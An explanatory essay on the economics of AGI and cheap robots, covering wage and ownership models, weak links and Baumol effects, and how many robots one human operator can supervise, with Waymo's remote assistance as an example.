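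Labour's share can be no more than H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo estimated that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and that computers could eventually perform up to 10^54. At that level, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But he put today's computers at 10^21, thousands of times less than all human brains together even on his lowest estimate, so the limit would approach zero only after an enormous expansion of computing.

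Yet Restrepo also proved that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If 1 percent of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wages. Moving them cannot raise total output if the economy is already efficient, so their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

The one-for-one model gives the opposite answer because workers also need other capital. Those who withdrew to a robot-free zone would have to outbid people who use buildings and vehicles with robots. In the worked example, once investors have chosen the mix, a unit of other capital costs 59 percent more to rent than before the robots came. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when the economy depends on other scarce resources. He adds that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce factors would still rise, and that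 "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of people as a group, but a tenant with no land and no shares would get only the wage.

His result is also about total wages, so some groups could still lose a great deal. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, workers take a sudden pay cut when their last tasks are automated, while those whose skills are still scarce earn large premiums for a time.

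In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured." Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation might not help workers. They note that wages have usually fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They think rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could still limit growth. They also worry that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth, which would violate the assumption behind both the proof and the wage formula above.

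Thompson and colleagues also expect the change to be slow. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that human labour would remain cheaper in many cases for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years, so some of these tasks must have been extremely expensive to automate. The estimate is two years old and covers only visual tasks, so it is weak evidence about a general-purpose robot that can learn many jobs.

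### Who owns the capital

If labour's share of income falls to a few percent, most income will come from what people own. Ownership is very unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini they found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

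| Group of American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock it owned in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% |
| Next 9 percent | 39% |
| Next 40 percent | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

People in the poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually a home. Trammell and Patel doubt this would help them, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or electricity. They expect the largest gains to go to new AI and robotics companies, many of which ordinary savers cannot invest in.

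Trammell and Patel also expect the gap to keep widening. The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, but until now the accumulation of capital has pushed returns down and wages up. Under full automation that would no longer happen, and a family that saved a little more than the others would pull further ahead every year. They say a global, highly progressive tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone breaking a rule or monopolising a market.

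Extreme inequality need not mean poverty, though. In the worked example, when investors choose the mix, the worker loses 0.14 in wages while the income from robots and other capital rises to 16.1. If workers as a group owned just 1 percent of that capital, they would receive 0.16, more than they had lost. The poorer half of American households own about 1 percent of the stock market. But 42 percent of Americans held no shares in 2022, and people without shares would have no such income to offset lower wages.

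Trammell sounded less worried about access to investments in the June 2026 interview. He said that private companies made up well under 20 percent of the value of American firms, excluding very small ones, and that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to do so that October. This weakens the claim that ordinary savers cannot buy in, but it doesn't help people who have nothing to invest.

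### Whether labour's share would really fall to zero

Albrecht (2026) replied to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, published in the economics newsletter *Economic Forces*. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to replace labor with capital and raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 50 or 70 percent, but he disputes that the share would therefore reach 100 percent. He argues that this would require either that machines replace people perfectly or that the return on capital stay above what investors require forever, however much capital there is.

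The progress that makes robots better at replacing people also makes older robots obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers also want about 3 percent a year for postponing spending, each new machine has to return about 33 percent a year for accumulation to continue, even when the world already has trillions of them. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and workers keep a share of income. Any shortage of land or energy would make this more likely.

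Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, but there is reason to worry about ownership even if the share never falls that far. A share of 30 percent would already be half of today's. He goes too far in saying that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. In the one-for-one model, a worker still earns as much as a robot that could replace her, and labour's share becomes small only as robots accumulate.

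His second objection is to the tax that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers require a certain return after tax, a tax on capital makes them invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. Firms then have fewer machines per worker, and wages fall. The more easily firms can switch between machines and people, the more the tax reduces capital and wages. So the conditions that make inequality explosive would also make this tax especially harmful to workers. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

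This is a serious problem for a tax introduced while most people still live on wages. It matters less as labour's share of output shrinks. If wages make up 3 percent of output, they cannot fall by more than 3 percent of output, and the government could hand out the tax revenue. In the one-for-one model, a tax that falls equally on robots and other capital does not change the wage as long as investment continues, because it does not change the mix of the two. The tax does slow growth, as Trammell and Patel admit.

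### When owners no longer need workers' savings

Workers also supply some of the savings that pay for new machines, so automation that cuts their pay could reduce the funding for further automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, asked when automation can continue without those savings. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income earned by physical capital and "artificial labour" (AI and robots) cover the full cost of maintaining the machines and automating new tasks.

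If workers in the earlier example save a tenth of their income and owners save a fifth, each group provides half of all savings before the robots arrive. With 20 robots per worker, the workers' share falls below 2 percent. Breakaway also requires the owners' savings to be large enough to fund the planned investment, so it depends on the cost of automating the next task as well as on how income is divided.

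Edhan and Hellman use almost the same production function, except that the elasticity between human and artificial labour can vary. More artificial labour always increases the savings available without workers. It reduces workers' total income only if the elasticity is above 1/a, which is 3 when a is a third. Berg and colleagues built their model for a different purpose, but their condition for an immediate fall in wages gives the same threshold when the elasticity between other capital and work is one. In both models, robots reduce pay only if they are similar enough to people, at least until owners build more of the other capital.

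Breakaway can happen while people still do much of the work. It can even happen while the latest round of automation is lowering output, if that round shifts enough income from workers to owners. Average pay in the remaining jobs is a poor guide to how workers are doing. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job survives until machines can do all its core tasks. Under that assumption, as automation nears completion, average pay in the surviving jobs can rise while the number of jobs and workers' total income both shrink towards zero. Their paper is theoretical and does not estimate how close any economy is to this point.

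Diamandis asked Musk who would buy the products if wages disappeared. The economists answer that the robots' owners would. Imas told Patel that automation would shrink the economy only if rich people reached a hard limit on what they want to buy and also refused to invest the rest, which he thinks is very unlikely. An economy could therefore grow quickly while most people had little to spend. Restrepo makes a similar point about work, writing that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed."

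### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have plenty of underused labour, so they can grow quickly by importing existing equipment and methods from elsewhere. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that this catch-up growth would end once capital can replace labour, because investors would no longer need to go where the workers are. Each country's income relative to the others would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

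The link between wages and the cost of a robot suggests that this would happen unevenly. A robot that costs $6,000 a year would undercut most workers in rich countries but not a factory worker who earns $3,000. Poor countries could keep attracting factories for a while, but their wages could not rise above the cost of a robot that does the same work, and that limit would fall as robots got cheaper.

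Natural resources would not make up the difference. They earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so the poorest countries would still have a small share of that income even if they owned all the resources. These countries often don't own all the resources within their borders. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

Imas is less sure that poor countries would fall behind. If free AI models stay only months behind the best private ones, he told Patel, every country will have the technology, and some may skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread there faster than in Germany. But a country can have the software and still lack robots. Trammell said governments should invest in the world's companies now, through a national fund or by helping citizens buy shares, without giving up on education. He thinks small savings could pay for a great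 deal if returns become very high, but the countries that most need these investments have the least money to make them.

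## The case that human work will stay valuable

The prediction that owners will receive almost all income depends on robots being able to do every job. If some necessary work still needs people, cheap robots could raise pay, because everything except that work would become plentiful. Some economists make the more modest point that wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls. Others expect people to keep jobs that robots could do better.

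### Why the slowest task limits output

Suppose a restaurant's robots can cook any meal instantly at no cost, but people still serve it. The restaurant can't feed more customers than its waiters can look after, so service becomes the bottleneck, or "weak link".

A standard formula describes a whole economy of this kind:

Y = [s A^r + (1−s)]^(1/r)

Y is output, and s is the share of spending that went to the tasks robots have taken over. A is how much of those tasks the robots do, compared with what people did before. The amount of all other work stays the same. The number r depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

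Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

If robots take over half of all tasks and do 20 times as much of them as people did, output rises only 1.9-fold. As that multiple grows without limit, output approaches 1/(1−s) times its original level, where s is the share of tasks automated. Automating half of all tasks can therefore at most double output, and automating 90 percent can raise it at most tenfold.

These limits depend heavily on the elasticity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), uses an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output at most 2.7-fold. At 0.75 the limit is a thousandfold, and at one or above there is no limit.

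The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If people used to do every task, automating 90 percent of them frees nine workers in ten. If all those workers can do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, ten times as much of that work gets done, and output can rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

| Share of tasks automated | Most that output can rise if displaced workers stay idle (elasticity 0.5) | If they move to the remaining tasks (0.5) | If they stay idle (0.3) | If they move (0.3) |
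|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |

So the size of the gain depends heavily on whether a displaced driver can become a nurse.

### Why the remaining work becomes expensive

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it, while a factory worker produces far more goods than before. Musicians' pay still has to rise or they will leave for better-paid jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

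In the formula, too, when robots do 20 times as much of half the tasks, those tasks become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. The other 95 percent goes to the people who do everything else.

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones notes, for example, that machines have cut the price of corn at the farm to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, which still need a lot of labour. Farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher.

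He concludes that if a machine is going to take someone's job, workers should hope it does the job far better than they did. The formula supports his conclusion. If robots take over half of all tasks but do only 20 percent more of them than people did, output rises by 9 percent and the robots' owners receive 45 percent of income. Workers' total pay falls by about 40 percent unless the displaced find other work. Total pay recovers only when robots do about 2.4 times as much as the people they replaced, and even then all of it goes to workers who kept their tasks.

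The speed of automation matters too. When threshing machines spread quickly in England, they took away farm labourers' winter work, and in 1830 the labourers rioted and destroyed the machines. Areas with plenty of other jobs had few riots or none.

The argument also applies within a single job. In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones thinks automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its pay, but automating all of them lowers it. His example of full automation is Uber drivers, whom Musk used as an example of people who would earn 20 times as much.

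Electricians' wages may show how much people can earn when their work is a bottleneck. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reported that construction workers on data centres earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites, and that some electricians make $260,000 a year. But a building boom would raise their pay even if AI had automated no other work, and a robot that could wire a building would end the shortage of electricians.

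### Weak links in past and future growth

To measure how much weak links have mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Automating more tasks raised capital's share, while falling costs on tasks already automated lowered it, roughly as one would expect from Baumol's argument.

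They also calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, would have disappeared. Improving machines on the same tasks soon adds little because the weak links limit output, so most growth came from using machines for more tasks.

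Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of how fast tasks were automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated that pace twofold, the minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

They calculate that infinitely productive software would make America only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of the economy. Infinitely productive AI for all office-type work, about a third of the economy, would add 18 percent at their elasticity of 0.3. Neither figure counts what the displaced workers would do instead. But if the figures are even roughly right, physical work is the main limit on output, which is a good argument for Musk's emphasis on robots.

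In their simulations, workers' share of income and the rate of growth depend on how far automation goes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, labour's share of income rises towards 100 percent, and growth eventually slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do everything, capital's share reaches 100 percent and growth explodes. If people's share of tasks shrinks forever but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at about 36 percent.

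In the simulation that continues past trends, these three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we cannot tell from today's stable wages and profits which one we are on. In a second simulation, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth approached 10 percent by 2040 in the March 2026 version of the paper, and Chad Jones's slides from May gave 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts it at 30 percent or more, because the blogger expects earlier automation.

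Coey (2026) thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*). History favours the economists. Chad Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive (article summarised in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

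But those computers could not do the remaining tasks, which general-purpose robots are meant to do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient through the night. Companies hope to sell humanoids for this kind of work.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model of bottleneck work to examine physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with movements any child can make while doing well at things adults find hard. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep doing it however much computing power there is. By Restrepo's definition, the value of one more hour of that work would rise without limit as the economy grew. If the task is possible but very expensive to automate, people keep doing it only while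 computing power stays limited.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, machines improve as they gather data. Even though tasks are complements, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises.

The bottleneck could also be a resource such as copper or electricity, in which case the high income would go to whoever owns the mines and power stations.

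### Higher wages from a smaller share

Wages can rise even if people lose tasks to robots, because the hourly wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts that share from 60 to 57 percent but raises output per hour by 10 percent, the wage rises by 4.5 percent.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor of MIT and B. N. Kausik, an independent researcher, ask when automation raises wages. They assume a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output, and prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Automation that lowers the labour share raises wages if the share is above that level and cuts them if it is already below.

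They then fitted a production function to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and found the share too high in all twelve. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the American share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. The American share fell by about 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, and they attribute 16 percent of real wage growth over the period to this fall. Better technology and more capital explain most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly after 1995, and they think this cut wage growth by about 6 percent.

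I would not put much weight on these numbers.

Whether a falling labour share raises wages in Autor and Kausik's model depends on the unit in which they measure capital. In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, a falling share raises wages whenever the share is above 1/ln(k), where k is capital per hour of work. With $200 of capital per hour, that threshold is 19 percent, far below any country's actual share. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and a falling share always lowers wages. They estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, so the simple version is a fair guide to the full one.

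Their result is also hard to reconcile with that of Jones and Tonetti, who reason that a firm automates a task as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself then adds nothing to output. In their account, labour's share of income falls first, and the extra output that could raise wages comes later, as the machine improves.

Autor and Kausik caution that wages fall if labour's share has fallen because firms gained market power. Even so, wages can rise while labour's share falls, as they did in America for decades. But that decline was slow, so it is poor evidence of what would happen to wages if the share collapsed to a few percent.

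### Which workers gain

An average wage can rise while many people's pay falls. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. In their model, AI replaces some workers one for one, but production also needs workers who help build AI, such as engineers, and workers who neither build it nor compete with it.

As AI improves, its price falls, and workers it can replace have to accept lower pay to compete with it, even though total output is rising. Workers who neither build AI nor compete with it see their pay rise in line with output. AI's builders see their pay rise faster than output, because other firms have to compete with the AI industry to hire them. The pay gap between the builders and the replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers would not narrow it. A monopoly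 supplier would charge more for AI and sell less of it, which would protect replaceable workers somewhat but reduce total output.

Jackson and Kanik put nurses and shop workers in the group whose pay keeps up with output. That is reasonable when the automation is software, but a robot that could lift patients or stock shelves would move many of them into the group whose pay falls.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* is more optimistic about the average wage, which falls in its model only if AI and labour are much easier to substitute for each other than standard estimates suggest. However, those estimates are based on machines that still needed people.

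### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people could have plenty of well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. His argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a robot can make 10 chairs or clean 20 rooms in a day, and a person can make one chair or clean 10 rooms. The robot is better at both, but it gives up half a chair for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chair. So it makes sense for the person to clean and the robot to make chairs. A person who cleans 10 rooms saves half a day of robot time, enough to make five chairs.

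The cleaner's wage therefore depends on how scarce robots are. If a robot rents for $400 a day, a cleaner who does half as much work in a day can earn up to $200. If a robot rents for $16 a day, which is roughly the $6,000 a year that a $20,000 humanoid might need to earn, no customer will pay the cleaner more than $8. The cleaner still has a comparative advantage in cleaning but can't afford housing on that wage.

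Smith's argument therefore holds only if something, such as a shortage of materials or energy, keeps robots or the chips that run them permanently scarce relative to the demand for their work.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, expects machines that can do all work to push wages down in the end. New technology might keep wages up for years, but innovation must eventually slow, leaving land and energy scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers died and labour became scarcer. Robots could keep working at such wages because they need only energy and repairs. They might also make food more expensive by competing for land.

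Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. These are personal judgements, not results from a model. They cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

Defenders of human work argue that people differ from horses, which engines replaced. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can use new technology and capital, while horses could not. People also own the machines, and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. But the reply was "I agree" when a reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough to eat.

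### Work that customers want a person to do

People might keep buying some services from other people even if robots were cheaper and better. Professional sport is the clearest case, since a robot sprinter would be no substitute for a human one.

A modest amount of such spending would support wages. In the earlier example with 20 robots per worker, when investors choose the mix, the owners' income is 16.1 and the worker's wage falls from 0.67 to 0.53. If the owners spent just over 4 percent of their income on services that only people could provide, the worker could earn as much as before the robots came. If they spent 10 percent, she could earn more than twice that.

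It is hard to say whether people would keep preferring human workers. Restrepo doubts that this preference would protect much work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked warmth, and whether patients would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI were as skilled as the best in the world. In his model, the preference only raises the computing power needed to replace people. Live performance may stay human because replacing it is not worth the computing power, but performers' wages would be capped like everyone else's.

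His examples are mostly services that people buy for the result. The argument is weaker for a wedding singer or a football team, because customers are paying partly for the people themselves.

It is also unclear how many people this could employ. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer horses than before the car. If a few owners have most of the money, they may not want the services of millions of people.

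### Jobs that survive and jobs that pay

Reason uses several of these arguments against Musk's federal cheques. Three centuries of labour-saving machines have not reduced the number of jobs, and many people still work in offices though they could do the same tasks from home. The magazine expects people to keep finding something to sell each other because they like human company. It cites translators, who faced capable AI early. By 2023 translation prices had fallen and customers were buying more. Some translators had moved into legal and medical work, some used AI to work faster, and some had left the field.

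On this view, a universal income would cause the unemployment it is meant to relieve, because a generous cheque would encourage people to stay at home just when AI is removing their old jobs and they need to look for new ones. How much cash payments reduce work is an empirical question, but the concern about timing is fair. If bottleneck work will provide the high wages and most of the extra output, a country loses a lot when displaced workers don't move into it.

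The article's weakness is that it counts jobs but gives almost no information about pay. It does not report what the remaining translators earned. Barnett observes that there is always a job for someone willing to work for little enough, and that few people would find this reassuring. The case against the cheques is strong if displaced workers can become electricians on data-centre wages, but weaker if the work left for them is cleaning rooms at $8 a day, because the economy would lose very little when they turned it down.

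## How many robots one person can direct

A contractor who directs 20 robots gets 20 robots' worth of work only if each one can work without her attention nearly all the time. Researchers call the number of robots one operator can keep usefully busy at once **fan-out**, and they have studied it since the early 2000s, mostly with drones and search robots.

### Calculating the limit

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without anyone's attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

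fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works, the operator has time to help 20 others, so she can direct at most 21 robots. If each robot needs help more than 5 percent of the time, or three minutes in every hour, one person can't direct 20.

| How long the robot works alone | Most robots per person if help takes 30 seconds | Most robots per person if help takes 5 minutes |
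|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 21 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 121 | 13 |
| 24 hours | 2,881 | 289 |

Helping robots faster also lets one person direct more of them, but a person can hardly understand and fix a problem in less than 10 or 20 seconds. The time between problems can grow from minutes to days, so whether one person can direct three robots or 3,000 depends mostly on how often each robot needs help.

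In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is one. In supervision, the robot does the work and a person steps in when it gets stuck or needs a decision, so she can look after several robots, perhaps several dozen. In goal-setting, a person only says what she wants done and could direct hundreds or thousands of robots.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* compares a car, where a person can drive only one at a time, with a manufacturing robot that runs for days or months after a day of setup. The manufacturing robot has an enormous fan-out, meaning one person can direct a great many of them, even though it isn't intelligent. This is possible because engineers have arranged its surroundings so that little unexpected happens. A kitchen robot has to handle unexpected events itself to reach the same fan-out.

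### What people manage in experiments

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004 with groups of eight people, who raced each other to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each player had 18 robots, and the first three to finish won money. The robots all had the same controls but differed in how well they handled obstacles.

| Type of robot | Average number kept busy, crowded maze | Average number kept busy, more open maze |
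|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better robots and an easier maze each raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. But even with the best robots in the easier maze, players kept only half their robots busy. The robots also never crashed or broke down, so players had less reason to watch them than a contractor would have.

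When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the team covered less than twice as much ground. The robots ran into trouble sooner, so the number a player kept busy fell from 4.4 to 1.6. A contractor would likewise gain less than expected from a robot with a faster arm but no better judgement.

Olsen and Wood first tried to predict fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, by measuring how long a robot could run before it got stuck. The predictions were too high. Players saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots short, safe tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. Neglect time, which is how long an operator leaves a robot alone, therefore depends on the operator's confidence as well as on the robot.

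### Why people fall short of the limit

The limit of 21 assumes that robots need help one after another in perfect order. On that schedule, an operator with 20 robots would be busy 95 percent of the time. Real robots will often need help at the same time. If the work and help periods vary at random around the same averages, the standard queueing model for one repairer and many machines puts about 17 of the 20 robots at work at any moment. A robot that stops waits almost a minute and a half on average before getting its 30 seconds of help. Ten more robots would add only three to the number working.

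Nobody can keep up that pace all day either. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the person in the example could direct 14 robots.

Interaction time also grows with the team. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. Olsen and Goodrich think recalling the context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If a contractor needs an extra 30 seconds to switch her attention from a cabinet to a leaking pipe, her limit drops from 21 robots to 11.

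Software can choose which robot the operator should attend to next, but it may choose badly. If it always picks the one making the least progress, it will keep sending her to a robot she should abandon, such as one with a broken wheel.

In a mixed team, one robot that needs frequent attention can limit how many robots a person can direct. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, test whether each robot can wait while the operator attends to all the others. Twenty identical robots from the example barely pass, because helping the other 19 takes nine and a half minutes. If one of them does delicate work and can run unattended for only five minutes, the team fails. The contractor would have to drop some robots or let the delicate one stand idle while it waits.

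The operator may also fail to notice that a robot needs her. Researchers call her grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the drones' waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones, far more than queues did.

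Adding the waiting time to the interaction time in the formula cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how the software helped. The smallest drop came when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones in trouble. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough. Applied to the earlier example, though, they would reduce 21 robots to somewhere between 7 and 13.

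A robot waiting for help loses only time, but one that goes wrong unnoticed can do far more harm. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that in time-critical work a late response to an urgent task can be catastrophic. If twenty robots each need help about every ten minutes, their operator makes more than 800 decisions in an eight-hour day. If she gets one in a thousand wrong, she makes about four mistakes a week. That hardly matters if a mistake means a badly folded towel, but if it means a cut gas pipe, she will start checking on robots that have not asked for help, and she can then run fewer of them.

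### One commander and 100 robots

The US military has tried much larger teams. DARPA, its research agency, wanted small infantry units to use swarms of drones and ground robots in cities, and ran six field experiments between 2017 and 2021. The last was at Fort Campbell, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

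The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the training town. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, instead of steering robots. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. Julie Adams, a professor at Oregon State University, told the university that this was like a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments.

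An algorithm estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, using data from body sensors and a noise meter. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 usable estimates were high enough to count as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that fan-out rises so much in a swarm because one command directs many robots. If a 30-second command sets ten robots to work, each takes only three seconds of the commander's time, and the limit in the earlier example rises from 21 to 201.

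This is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how many robots a contractor could direct. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped build the system. The team prepared mission plans in advance. Other people changed the drones' batteries, and somebody walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the mock enemy had disabled. Printed tags stood in for bombs and enemy fighters, so the robots did not have to recognise the real things. The robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and if one failed, the commander could send another.

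Ten robots can survey a town on one shared command, but if they are installing ten different kitchens, they will get stuck for different reasons, and somebody has to understand each one.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are a better test, because they are already a business and each car meets its own problems. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 its fleet of 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 cars.

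When a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to, it sends a request to an agent, who advises it but does not drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. The agents' work is supervision in the sense used above.

The ratio of 43 cars per agent needs two corrections before anyone compares it with Musk's driver and 20 cars. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. If cars in service average 20 miles an hour, four million miles a week take 200,000 hours, which means about 17 cars are on the road for each agent on duty. The agents may also have spent much of their time waiting for requests, so they could perhaps handle more cars.

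The other correction is for working hours. Musk's driver runs 20 cars around the clock, but one person works only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Filling 70 posts day and night takes nearly 300 employees, or about one for every ten cars, not counting the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

The advocacy site Human Progress (2026) argued that if 70 people can cover 3,000 cars, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone. That inference is fair, since the agents' combined hours come to less than two minutes per ride even if they never pause. But the figures do not show neglect time, which the companies have not disclosed. Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators, including Waymo, Tesla and the truck company Aurora, how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Axios' *Senator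 calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he then urged federal safety officials to investigate.

Motional, another of the seven, came closest to an answer. It told Markey that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and that such obstacles now account for about 6 percent. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. The company has solved much of that problem, but these are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show that its cars need people less often overall.

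The companies have made missed requests less harmful by designing vehicles to stop. Aurora (2026) told Markey that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The operator's absence then causes a delay rather than deaths. Some household jobs are harder to abandon safely, such as frying food or lifting an elderly person out of the bath.

Another risk is that remote agents give vehicles wrong advice. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, although every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions.
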